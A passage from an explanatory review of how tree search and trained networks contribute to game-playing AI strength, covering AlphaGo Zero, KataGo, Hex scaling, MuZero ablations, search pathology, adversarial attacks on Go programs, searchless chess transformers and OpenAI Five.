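| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, a program that used search, had beaten the European champion Fan Hui, and ran on 176 graphics processors in this tournament. Adding search to the same network raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it is too large to measure directly and depends on results against players in between.

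*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) rated several networks of KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns much as AlphaZero does, at different amounts of search. Each network's rating rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of simulations per move, so every doubling of the search added about the same number of points. Compared with no search, the strongest network gained about 325 points from 8 simulations and about 1,762 from 512, or roughly 240 points per doubling between the two. The paper estimates that the larger gain took the network from the level of a weak professional to more than 600 points above the best human player. It also cites ratings for a replica of AlphaZero, which gained 1,040 points in Go when its search grew from 800 simulations to 16,000, again about 240 points per doubling.

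On that graph, the lines for KataGo's weaker and stronger networks had similar shapes, with the stronger networks' lines higher up. Search therefore still helped as the network improved, at least over the range shown. The tests of Leela's transformer gave a similar result in chess, where a better network kept nearly all of its advantage when both sides searched four times as long.

In the first AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues plotted each program's rating against its thinking time in chess and shogi. They set the zero point at the rating of Stockfish in chess, and Elmo in shogi, with 40 milliseconds per move. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than either opponent did. The curves are good evidence that AlphaZero's search kept finding improvements but, like the matches, they don't separate the effect of MCTS from that of the network. If Stockfish had the same small hash table as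 in the 2017 match, the table would also have handicapped it more in long searches than in short ones.

More recent measurements in chess show diminishing returns from additional search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-type network, with 6.32 million parameters, for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The finished network then played 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which was limited to a fixed number of positions per move. Braun tested each of the network's search budgets against Stockfish at two of these limits and based the rating on the closer match.

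| Searches per move | Rating (95% confidence interval) | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 (1,608–1,710) | | |
| 100 | 2,456 (2,400–2,512) | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 (2,875–2,977) | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 (3,065–3,163) | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 (3,206–3,297) | 137 | 41 |

The first hundred searches added more to the program's rating than the last 99,000. Doubling the number of searches added less and less, whereas in KataGo's case the gain from a doubling held steady. Two features of the test probably exaggerate the decline. Draws compress ratings at the top, and the share of draws in the matches used to calculate these ratings rose from 24% without search to 56% with the longest search. With the two largest search budgets, the program also explored 4 and 16 lines at a time, so it chose some lines before it had the results of others.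 The ratings are approximate, since the two matches at 100 searches gave 2,328 and 2,456. Even so, the rating was still rising at 100,000 searches, which took an estimated five seconds or less.

### One position instead of all of them

The same playing strength can come from a well-trained network with little search or from a weaker one with more. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra search makes up for less training in Hex. In this game, players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, which can be any size, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. On boards up to 9×9, a program called MoHex plays perfectly, so Jones could set perfect play at a rating of zero and measure how far below it each program was.

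Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-type networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved each network at several stages of training, which gave 2,800 versions, and on each board size had every pair of versions play 1,024 games. Training used search trees of 64 positions. To measure the exchange rate between training and search, Jones took versions trained on the 9×9 board and varied the tree from 1 position, which amounts to playing without search, to 512.

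Using ten times as much computation in training could cut the computation needed during play to reach the same rating by a factor of about fifteen. If a lightly trained network needed a tree of 150 positions to reach some rating, a network of the same size with ten times the training would need about 10. This held until the tree was down to a single position, which left no search to remove.

Jones had expected computation during play to be much "cheaper" than training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move only for the position on the board, while training has to improve the network across all the positions it could meet, most of which will never occur in any particular game.

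The exchange rate also suggests when search is the better bargain. Let T be the cost of training a program and S the total cost of search over all the moves it will ever play. Ten times the training reduces S to S/15, so it pays off only if

10T + S/15 < T + S

which means that S must be more than about 9.6 times T. More training therefore suits a program that millions of people will use. For one that will play a few tournaments, it is cheaper to search.

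Hex on a 9×9 board is a very small game compared with chess or Go. One consumer graphics card could train a network to play it perfectly in under three hours, after which search could not improve the network's play. The computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that trend continued to a 19×19 board, the size used for Go, training would need nearly 300 million times as much computation as on 9×9. This extrapolation goes far beyond the boards Jones tested, but it shows how a network could make search unnecessary in a small game and still be far from replacing it in a large one. Every network in the study also learned from games played with search, so the results don't show whether the exchange rate would hold for networks trained without it.

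In poker, Modicum used search and beat Baby Tartanian8 after far less preparation, but the two programs differed in too many other ways to show how much preparation search can replace.

### Positions that need more calculation

A standard network performs the same number of steps on every position, however difficult, while a search can run longer on harder ones. If some positions cannot be solved in a fixed number of steps, no amount of training will let such a network handle them all, and search will remain useful.

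A theorem about chess seems to support this. *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n*n Chess Requires Time Exponential in N* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) proves that the time needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board, in a version of chess played on n×n squares, with more pieces on larger boards and without the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves with no capture or pawn move. Such a proof works by translating other problems into chess. For any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, one can construct a position on a large enough board in which White has a forced win exactly when the answer is yes. Some of those problems are known to need exponential time, so perfect play in this version of chess must need it too.

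The size of the game tree alone does not prove this. Fraenkel later pointed out that Nim can have more possible moves than chess, yet it has a very easy winning strategy.

The theorem has little bearing on ordinary chess, because it describes how difficulty grows with n and sets no minimum for any particular board. The 8×8 board has finitely many positions, so a table listing the best move in each would give perfect play in a single step. That table would be too large to build, but this limit doesn't follow from the theorem. A network might also manage with something much smaller than the table, since it only needs to play well in positions that come up in games, while the theorem concerns perfect play in the hardest possible positions.

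The theorem applies to every method of choosing a move, so even on large boards it gives no special reason to use search. A search with a reasonable time limit cannot play perfectly either. In principle, training could also do the exponential work in advance and store the results in a network's weights.

Despite the similar name, the theorem about chess does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was first stated 18 years after the theorem was proved. The hypothesis was an unproved assumption from 1999 about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain type of logical formula can be made true. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. Many other hardness results assumed this. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that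 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than that bound.

### Search in training and search during play

If the need for calculation explains why search helps, search should help most in tasks that require planning. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues tested this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), using MuZero, which searches with a learned model of the rules. Their eight tasks were Go on a 9×9 board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, three maze and arcade games, and three simulated control problems, such as making a figure stand up.

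MuZero uses search to produce the move probabilities that its network learns to copy, to pick moves in training games, and to pick moves after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these three uses on and off. They scored each version on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the full program, and took the median across tasks. Versions that didn't use search to produce the move probabilities still looked one step ahead to compute them.

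| Search for learning targets | Search for moves in training | Search for moves after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Once the network had learned from that search, searching after training added less than 10 percentage points in the median task. It helped strongly only in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, where the program has to swing a jointed pendulum upright.

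The Go result fits the idea that search helps with hard planning problems, but the Sokoban result fits less well. Sokoban is a standard test of planning because a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, yet extra search after training helped only slightly. Looking just two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results in both Sokoban and Go. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments, perhaps including Sokoban, require less sophisticated reasoning than people assume.

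These scores can't be compared directly with AlphaGo Zero's 2,130 Elo points. In most of the tasks, the program faces the same fixed environment it trained in, and a policy that collects 90% of the available reward may be good enough. But in a two-player game, a slightly stronger opponent can win nearly every time.

Hamrick and colleagues also gave the trained programs more search than they had used in training. At 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the normal budget of 10 to 150 simulations, depending on the task. One likely cause is that small errors in MuZero's learned model accumulate along a line of play. When the team replaced the learned model with the real simulator, scores on most tasks improved with more search, but the typical gain was only about 2 points.

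Unreliable value estimates also made search less effective. In one experiment, the search used the real simulator but ignored the policy network and examined every move in turn. In Sokoban, five steps of this search were enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value, but the program did far worse than when it followed the policy network. The value network had learned from games in which the program rarely made bad moves, so its estimates were least reliable for those moves, and this search examined them as often as good ones. Ataraxos had the same problem in Stratego when its developers removed the penalty that kept its search close to the network's policy.

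Search was also a poor substitute for experience. The team trained versions of MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man, and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Searching with the learned model helped slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores fell sharply beyond that. Searching with the real simulator gave larger gains, especially for versions that had seen few mazes, but the gains levelled off well below the score of a version trained directly on the new mazes.

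### Game trees in which deeper search plays worse

Errors in the evaluation can make search harmful even when the rules are exact. Suppose an evaluation labels positions as won or lost and is right 90% of the time. Black has three possible replies, and White is winning after each of them. Minimax takes the lowest of the three scores, so it gives the right answer only if all three are correct. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is 0.9³, or about 73%, compared with 90% for scoring the original position directly.

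In other positions minimax makes the estimate more accurate, and whether search helps overall depends on the game. In the early 1980s, researchers found a family of artificial games in which deeper minimax search led to worse decisions, an effect they called pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews later attempts to explain why chess programs don't suffer from it. In the artificial games, the result at the end of each line was random and independent of its neighbours. In most real games, successive positions tend to have similar values, so the errors and results are far from independent. Pathology is also worse when players have many moves to choose from and when the evaluation can give only a few different scores. Certain parts of chess and some variants of the board game kalah do show pathology, however.

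Nguyen and Ramanujan then asked whether MCTS can be pathological too. They invented games in which every position is a win for one side. The winning player always has one move that is guaranteed to keep the win, and each other move loses it with a probability called the critical rate. The number of winning moves therefore ranges from all of them at a critical rate of 0 to only one at a rate of 1.

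To see whether real games look like this, they used Stockfish to estimate critical rates for chess positions. The rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled, so nearly every alternative to the best move in those positions would hand the advantage to the opponent. Chess is probably more forgiving than this suggests, because they counted any positive score as a win and any negative one as a loss. A move that turned a slight advantage into a slight disadvantage therefore counted as a losing blunder.

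They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran MCTS without a policy network, using between 10 and 100,000 simulations and evaluations with the same pattern of errors as Stockfish's. At a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions under every setting they tried. At 0.9 it did so mainly in games with many moves per position and in searches that explored widely. At 0.5 the effect almost disappeared. Searching deeper with alpha-beta also led to worse decisions, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

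They also proved that MCTS can get worse with more search even if every evaluation is correct. The trouble comes from averaging. Take a game with a critical rate of 1 and two moves in each position, and suppose White has one winning move and one losing move. The table shows what share of the later positions are wins for White:

| Half-moves after White's choice | After the winning move | After the losing move |
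|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

Both columns approach two-thirds because the tree includes every blunder by either side. A search that spread its simulations evenly would become less able to distinguish the two moves as the tree grew. MCTS normally avoids this by sending most simulations to the better moves, and the proof applies only if the exploration constant is very large, above 6,000 for a search of 800 positions. But in the experiments, pathology often appeared with much smaller constants. Nguyen and Ramanujan did not demonstrate it in a real game, and they recommend that anyone using MCTS first plot performance against the amount of search.

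Joshi reports a case from actual chess in 2025. It involved odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without a piece to make the game more even. When Leela played without its queen against a fixed opponent, using its usual search, its win rate rose to 35.25% at 800 positions per move and then fell to 25.40% as the search grew. More search stopped helping at about 10,000 positions per move when Leela started without a rook, and at about 20,000 when it started without a knight.

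The cause here differs from the one in Nguyen and Ramanujan's games. With a longer search, Leela plays more like the strongest programs in normal chess, and Joshi notes that this style is weaker in odds games. This is probably because ordinary search evaluates moves against good replies. A player without a queen loses to good replies whatever it does, so its best practical chance is to set problems that a weaker opponent will get wrong. Joshi's modified search, which stops refining the opponent's replies after a few visits, won 57.81% of its games with the same 800 positions.

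### Opponents that exploit the evaluation

Ratings measure average strength against ordinary opponents, and KataGo with search is rated far above any human. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it, using only games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network during its own search to predict KataGo's moves, but it had no access to the weights.

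The first adversary got KataGo's network to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against the network without search. When KataGo searched with only 8 simulations per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. It rose to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly instead of assuming there was none.

The team then blocked this trick by forbidding premature passes, and trained a new adversary. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Search was a much weaker defence against this attack:

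| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary used 600 simulations per move, and human amateurs could beat it. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

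KataGo's predictions show why search helped so little. Its predicted chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of a typical game, and often dropped only one move before it lost the ring. Because its network misjudged nearly all the positions leading up to the capture, searching further ahead mostly added more wrong evaluations to the average. A search that reached the capture would get the right answer, but the policy network was unlikely to guide it there. More search did make KataGo's evaluations of the decisive positions more accurate, and the adversary's win rate fell accordingly.

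People can use the same attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 simulations per move.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but the team trained new ones that won with larger or differently shaped rings. One won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo at 65,536 simulations per move.

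They also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations, but it weakened faster than the ring attacks as KataGo searched more. The punishment comes only a few moves after the mistake, so a longer search is probably more likely to find it.

For another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo through nine rounds against successive adversaries. The final version still lost 42% of games to the last adversary at 65,536 simulations. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the blind spot came from how convolutional networks process the board, but ring attacks beat the transformer too. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that plays only itself faces opponents with the same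 blind spot, so neither side tries the attack, and the searches that generate the training data seldom expose the flaw.

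## Chess networks that play without tree search

Jones's networks could learn Hex on a 9×9 board so well that search no longer improved their play. Chess networks are far from perfect play, but the best now play strongly without building a search tree. They learned this mostly by distillation from engines that do search.

### Learning from Stockfish's scores

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran the first large test of this approach at Google DeepMind. They collected 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and took every different position from them, about 530 million in all. In each position, Stockfish 16 searched every legal move for 50 milliseconds. A standard formula converted its scores into estimated winning chances:

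winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.368 × score in pawns))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and an advantage of three becomes 75%. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion of these action values, one for each pair of position and move. A single copy of Stockfish would take about 24 years to compute them.

The team then trained transformers of three sizes, the largest with 270 million parameters, to predict the values. The network takes a position, written as a line of text, and one legal move. It outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100%, and the average of that distribution is the move's predicted value. To play, a short program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest value.

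Memorising positions would not help a network much, because almost every chess game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Ruoss and colleagues also tested the network on 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if the network got every move right.

### Two ratings for one network

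The largest network reached a rating of 2,895 against humans in blitz (fast games) on Lichess. When it played mostly against other programs on the same site, its rating was 2,299.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap of almost 600 points. First, humans tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on, and the network was bad at finishing games from winning positions. ChessBench gives every forced mate a value of 100%, so a mate in three moves scores no better than a mate in five. The network also has no record of its earlier moves, so it can switch back and forth between winning plans until it makes a mistake. Second, most humans on Lichess rarely play programs, which leaves few games to connect the two groups' ratings. Third, a chess master who looked at some of the games found occasional tactical errors, which programs probably punish more often than humans do.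 The team did not measure how much each reason contributed.

The paper describes a rating of 2,895 as grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) argues that the evidence does not support this description. Online ratings are well above over-the-board tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in games with long thinking times. Extra time would probably favour the human, because the network does the same calculation however long it has. The only published games against a person outside Lichess seem to be five reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), all won by a newer Leela network playing without search against a player rated above 2100.

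The player that Ruoss and colleagues entered on Lichess was also not entirely searchless. Its input showed only the current board, so a separate rule checked whether a move would repeat a position for the third time, which is a draw. And when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99%, the program used Stockfish to choose among them. Stockfish chose moves only in positions that were already won, but those were the positions the network had trouble finishing.

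### The same networks with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament between their networks and three engines, with 400 games for each pair. The table gives ratings on a scale where their largest network, here called the ChessBench transformer, is fixed at 2,299. "Policy" means playing the network's most probable move. "Value" means evaluating the position after each legal move and playing the move that leads to the best one.

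| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Time per move (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | 1,777 | 56.1% | 5 |
| AlphaZero, value | 1,992 | 82.0% | 127 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% | 293 |
| Leela, policy | 2,292 | 88.6% | 4 |
| Leela, value | 2,418 | 95.9% | 117 |
| Leela, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% | 116 |
| ChessBench transformer | 2,299 | 95.4% | 57 |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% | 1,525 |
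| Stockfish, 1.5 s for each position | 2,935 | 100% | 1,501 |

The rows for AlphaZero and Leela are the most useful for judging how much search helps, because each engine used the same network in all of its rows. Searching with 400 simulations per move added 693 points for AlphaZero and 566 for Leela, compared with playing by policy alone. Four hundred simulations is a tiny fraction of the search AlphaZero ran for each move in its matches against Stockfish.

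The ChessBench transformer was rated 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data, a gap that corresponds to scoring about 9 points in 100 games. That version was weakened by having to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones. With about the same total time but without a fixed time per move, Stockfish was rated 224 points higher.

Ruoss and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between engines. AlphaZero, Leela and Stockfish had information about earlier moves in the game, which the transformer did not. AlphaZero and Leela also learned from self-play rather than from another engine's scores, and their developers built the networks mainly to guide a search rather than to play by policy alone.

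### Chessformer

Leela's developers have since made much stronger networks for play without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) described an early version of their Chessformer design, which outperformed the ChessBench transformer with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. In May 2026, Monroe and colleagues published results for the 191-million-parameter network that had added over 100 points to Leela's rating with search. They tested it without search in a new tournament, again fixing the ChessBench transformer's rating at 2,299.

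| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2,374 ± 37 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, value | 2,466 ± 36 | 97.2% | 152 |
| ChessBench transformer | 2,299 ± 36 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Leela's older convolutional network, policy | 2,096 ± 40 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Leela's older convolutional network, value | 2,168 ± 36 | 92.5% | 249 |

Playing by policy takes one run of the network. Playing by value takes one run for each legal move, which is 20 times as much computation at the paper's assumed average of 20 legal moves. Even when playing by policy, Chessformer was 75 points stronger than the ChessBench transformer and used less than a fiftieth of the computation.

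Part of the reason is how the networks represent the board. The ChessBench transformer reads the squares in a single line, which puts opposite corners as far apart as possible even though a bishop can move between them in one turn. Chessformer adjusts the links between squares to suit the position. When Monroe and colleagues trained small networks of about 4 million parameters, those with adjustable links scored 83 points higher than those that gave each square a fixed label. Monroe and Chalmers conclude that a design suited to chess can largely substitute for size. However, the comparison with the ChessBench transformer doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because Chessformer was also trained on Leela's search instead of Stockfish's and received the previous seven positions as input.

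The older convolutional network in this table is probably not the Leela network that Ruoss and colleagues tested, which was about 200 points stronger when playing by policy. They also called their network, T82, convolutional. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes a transformer, also named T82, with the same number of layers and the same width as theirs.

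In some positions, a network without search can do better than a very long search. In one game Monroe and Chalmers cite, Leela built a fortress in a losing position against Stockfish. Their network gave a draw a probability of 76% and put 93% of its policy on the only move that held the position. Stockfish, after searching 11 billion positions, still scored it as +7 for itself, and its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers picked the example to illustrate their network's strengths, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

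### Is looking one move ahead a search?

The ChessBench transformer and the value-based players compare every legal move before choosing one. Ruoss and colleagues call this playing without explicit search, while Monroe and Chalmers describe playing by value as "emulating a search of depth 1".

Playing by value is the shallowest possible form of explicit search. It counts as explicit search because a program outside the network generates the positions and compares them. The program never generates the opponent's replies, so the network's estimate must already reflect them, including recaptures like the one that took White's queen in the minimax example.

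The ChessBench transformer is harder to classify. It takes the current position and a move as input, so the program around it never generates the resulting position, and the network has to account for the move's effect itself. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks that score the position after the move, which the program does generate. When they trained small networks of both kinds on 40 million examples each, the two were equally strong within the margin of error. Classifying one as search and the other as searchless would therefore distinguish between players of practically the same strength.

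Policy play is a clearer example of searchless play because it runs the network once, without comparing the positions that follow each move. Whether looking one move ahead also counts as searchless matters most for the highest ratings. Chessformer's rating is 2,466 with this lookahead and 2,374 without it. Lookahead raised the ratings of the other networks in the two tables by 72 to 215 points.

Tree search gained far more from a similar amount of time. In the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela took about 117 milliseconds to evaluate every legal move and 116 to run 400 simulations, but it was 440 points stronger with the simulations. The times were so close because the value-based program evaluated its moves one at a time. Evaluating them together would have saved time without making it play better.

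Another borderline design moves the look-ahead into the network. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a chess network called DiffuSearch with discrete diffusion, a technique that builds an output by refining it over several passes. They use it for long-term planning without a separate search procedure, so it has no explicit search in the sense used here, but it does extra computation before each move for much the same purpose. Ordinary chess networks may also look ahead within their layers, and researchers have examined their internal calculations to investigate this.

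### Training a network to play alone

Leela's policy learns to match the share of search visits each move receives. Miłosz and colleagues argue that these shares are a poor target for a network that will play without search. A search visits some moves just to check them, so the shares are only a rough guide to which move a searchless player should choose. The training games also come from a stronger player that uses search. A network playing without search makes more mistakes and reaches positions that are less common in those games.

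In August 2026 they tried to correct this by training Leela's released network further on games it played against itself without search. The network has the same dimensions as the Chessformer that Monroe and colleagues tested. After every move, the training program compares the player's expected scores before and after it. Suppose the network estimates the player's expected score as 0.50 points before a move and the opponent's as 0.42 after it. The player's expected score is now 1 − 0.42 = 0.58, an increase of 0.08, so training makes that move more probable.

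Without a safeguard, this process quickly becomes repetitive. Moves that look good become more probable, and the network stops trying the others, so training never tests whether they were better. A network trained this way played the same first four half-moves 99.9% of the time. In their preferred version, Miłosz and colleagues added a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. They compared this with a standard method, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over all legal moves, and with a network trained only to reproduce the solutions of puzzles. They trained every version for 2,000 steps.

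| Further training | All puzzles | Puzzles rated 2400 or higher | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Self-play, keeping the original network's promising moves | 94.7% | 62.2% | +16.6 ± 8.3 |
| Self-play, spreading probability over all moves | 94.9% | 62.3% | −5.8 ± 8.3 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258.0 ± 9.1 |

The second row shows the largest gain in strength of any version rated. In a 1,000-game match against the original network, that version won 361 games, drew 318 and lost 321. Miłosz and colleagues call this a slender advantage and caution that picking the best of many settings probably exaggerates it. The improvement in tactics was clearer: the network solved 81% of mates in four, up from 77%.

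The network trained on puzzle solutions improved most at puzzles but won only 169 of 1,000 games against the original and lost 730. The test puzzles weren't in its training set, so it had really become better at solving puzzles. Miłosz and colleagues attribute its poor results in games to the choice of training positions. A typical Lichess puzzle has a single winning move, while many positions in a game have several reasonable moves and nothing to win immediately. A network trained on puzzles gets no practice in the positions its own play leads to. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the puzzle network also learned from given solutions instead of from the results of its own moves.

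There was a similar but smaller gap between puzzle-solving and playing strength in the earlier tournament by Ruoss and colleagues. The ChessBench transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, but was 171 points weaker in games. It also solved far more puzzles than Leela's policy network, but was only about as strong in games.

Self-play training mostly corrected errors where the network had already ranked the right move highly. The original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of about 232,000 puzzle positions, and in 71% of those the right move was its second choice. The training corrected 29% of these cases. It corrected none of the 390 positions in which the original network had given the right move a probability below 5%. Such moves rarely come up in self-play, so the network seldom has a chance to learn that they work.

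### How much search the networks replace

These networks can play without the search that an engine runs before each move, with some loss of strength, but their training has still relied on search. Stockfish searched for the equivalent of 24 years to label ChessBench, and Chessformer learned from games that Leela had played with search. Ruoss and colleagues point out that their method needs a strong engine to copy and is unlikely to produce a player much stronger than that engine. The further training by Miłosz and colleagues used no search, but it started from a network that had already learned from search.

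The best searchless players have caught up with some older players that search. Chessformer, playing by value, is rated 2,466, almost exactly the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Leela's T82 network, with the same number of simulations, is rated almost 400 points higher. The comparison is approximate because the ratings come from separate tournaments, though they share a fixed point.

The remaining errors tend to involve long calculations. Miłosz and colleagues measured how often the original Leela network played out a forced mate correctly without search:

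| Length of mate, in moves | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The network solves a smaller share of longer mates, and the extra chances to go wrong can't alone explain the decline. If it found each move as reliably as it finds a mate in one, it would solve more than 99% of the mates in five.

Better networks also strengthen engines that search, so searchless networks have to match stronger opponents as they improve. Chessformer was 278 points stronger than Leela's older convolutional network when both played by policy alone, but only about 110 points stronger in matches that Monroe and colleagues ran with full search. The smaller difference suggests that search made up for some of the older network's mistakes. However, the two tests used different openings and opponents, and draws may have reduced the measured difference in the second.

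How well a network plays can also depend heavily on the kind of position it was trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the best moves in ChessBench and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess it came third of six, 115 points above the middle version. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting back row, it came fifth, 124 points below the same version. It still made legal moves more than 99% of the time, so it had learned how the pieces move, but it was worse at choosing good moves from unfamiliar starting positions.

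Mészáros and colleagues contrast this with Stockfish, which searches in the same way in both games. On Lichess the transformer's rating was about the same in the two games, perhaps because human opponents also rely on familiar openings and patterns. The transformer was weak, rated only about 1,550 there, so stronger networks might adapt better. The transformer also came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, but that was a less fair test. Neither its training nor its input included the rule that Black wins by capturing all the pawns, whereas its opponents were versions of an engine programmed for the variant.

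### Would better networks close the gap?

The gap could be due to the particular networks researchers have trained so far. Ruoss and colleagues say larger models might close it, or closing it might take better designs, training methods or data.

Enlarging one chess network from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised its rating by 234 points, but enlarging it again to 270 million added only 40. Making a small network deeper without adding parameters stopped helping at about 16 layers. These tests used one general-purpose design, however, and Chessformer later did better with fewer parameters.

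Small networks that learned a value for positions or moves were about 250 points stronger than one that learned only Stockfish's best move, even with the same number of examples. But giving Stockfish ten times as long to label each move brought no clear improvement on puzzles. Some of the ChessBench transformer's faults have obvious remedies, such as recording the number of moves to mate or including the history of the game.

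Searchless networks can still improve, and none of these experiments shows a limit they could never pass. But so far, search has kept most of its benefit even with a better network. In the tournament by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's policy network was rated 515 points higher than AlphaZero's. Adding 400 simulations still raised Leela's rating by 566 points, compared with 693 for AlphaZero.

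## Games mastered without search at play time

Chess networks still play worse without search than with it. In several other games, trained policy networks that choose each action directly have reached or passed the level of the best humans. OpenAI Five did this in Dota 2 in 2019, and a program for the browser game Generals.io did it in 2026. AlphaStar in StarCraft II and DeepNash in Stratego came close.

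In these games, search may have been unnecessary, impossible in the time available, or never tried. Beating humans doesn't show that it was unnecessary, because a program that beats humans might still play much better with search.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one hero, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which ran a copy of a 159-million-parameter network for each hero. About 7.5 times a second, each copy received some 16,000 values describing the game, gave every available action a probability, and picked one at random according to those probabilities.

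OpenAI trained the network by self-play with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an action more probable if it led to a better result than the network predicted, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The network played 80% of its games against the current version of itself and 20% against older versions. It received rewards for winning and for intermediate successes such as collecting resources. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months.

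In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public and won 99.4% of them, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Twenty-nine teams beat it. The games were limited to 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules decided which items OpenAI Five bought.

Berner and colleagues later trained a second network from scratch, using the final version of their training setup. After two months of training, it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Much improvement was still possible beyond the level of the world champions, and in this case it came from more efficient training.

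OpenAI Five did use search before the game began, when the teams take turns choosing heroes. With 17 heroes, there are only 4,900,896 possible pairings of teams, so OpenAI used the network to estimate the chance of winning for each one. It then chose heroes by minimax.

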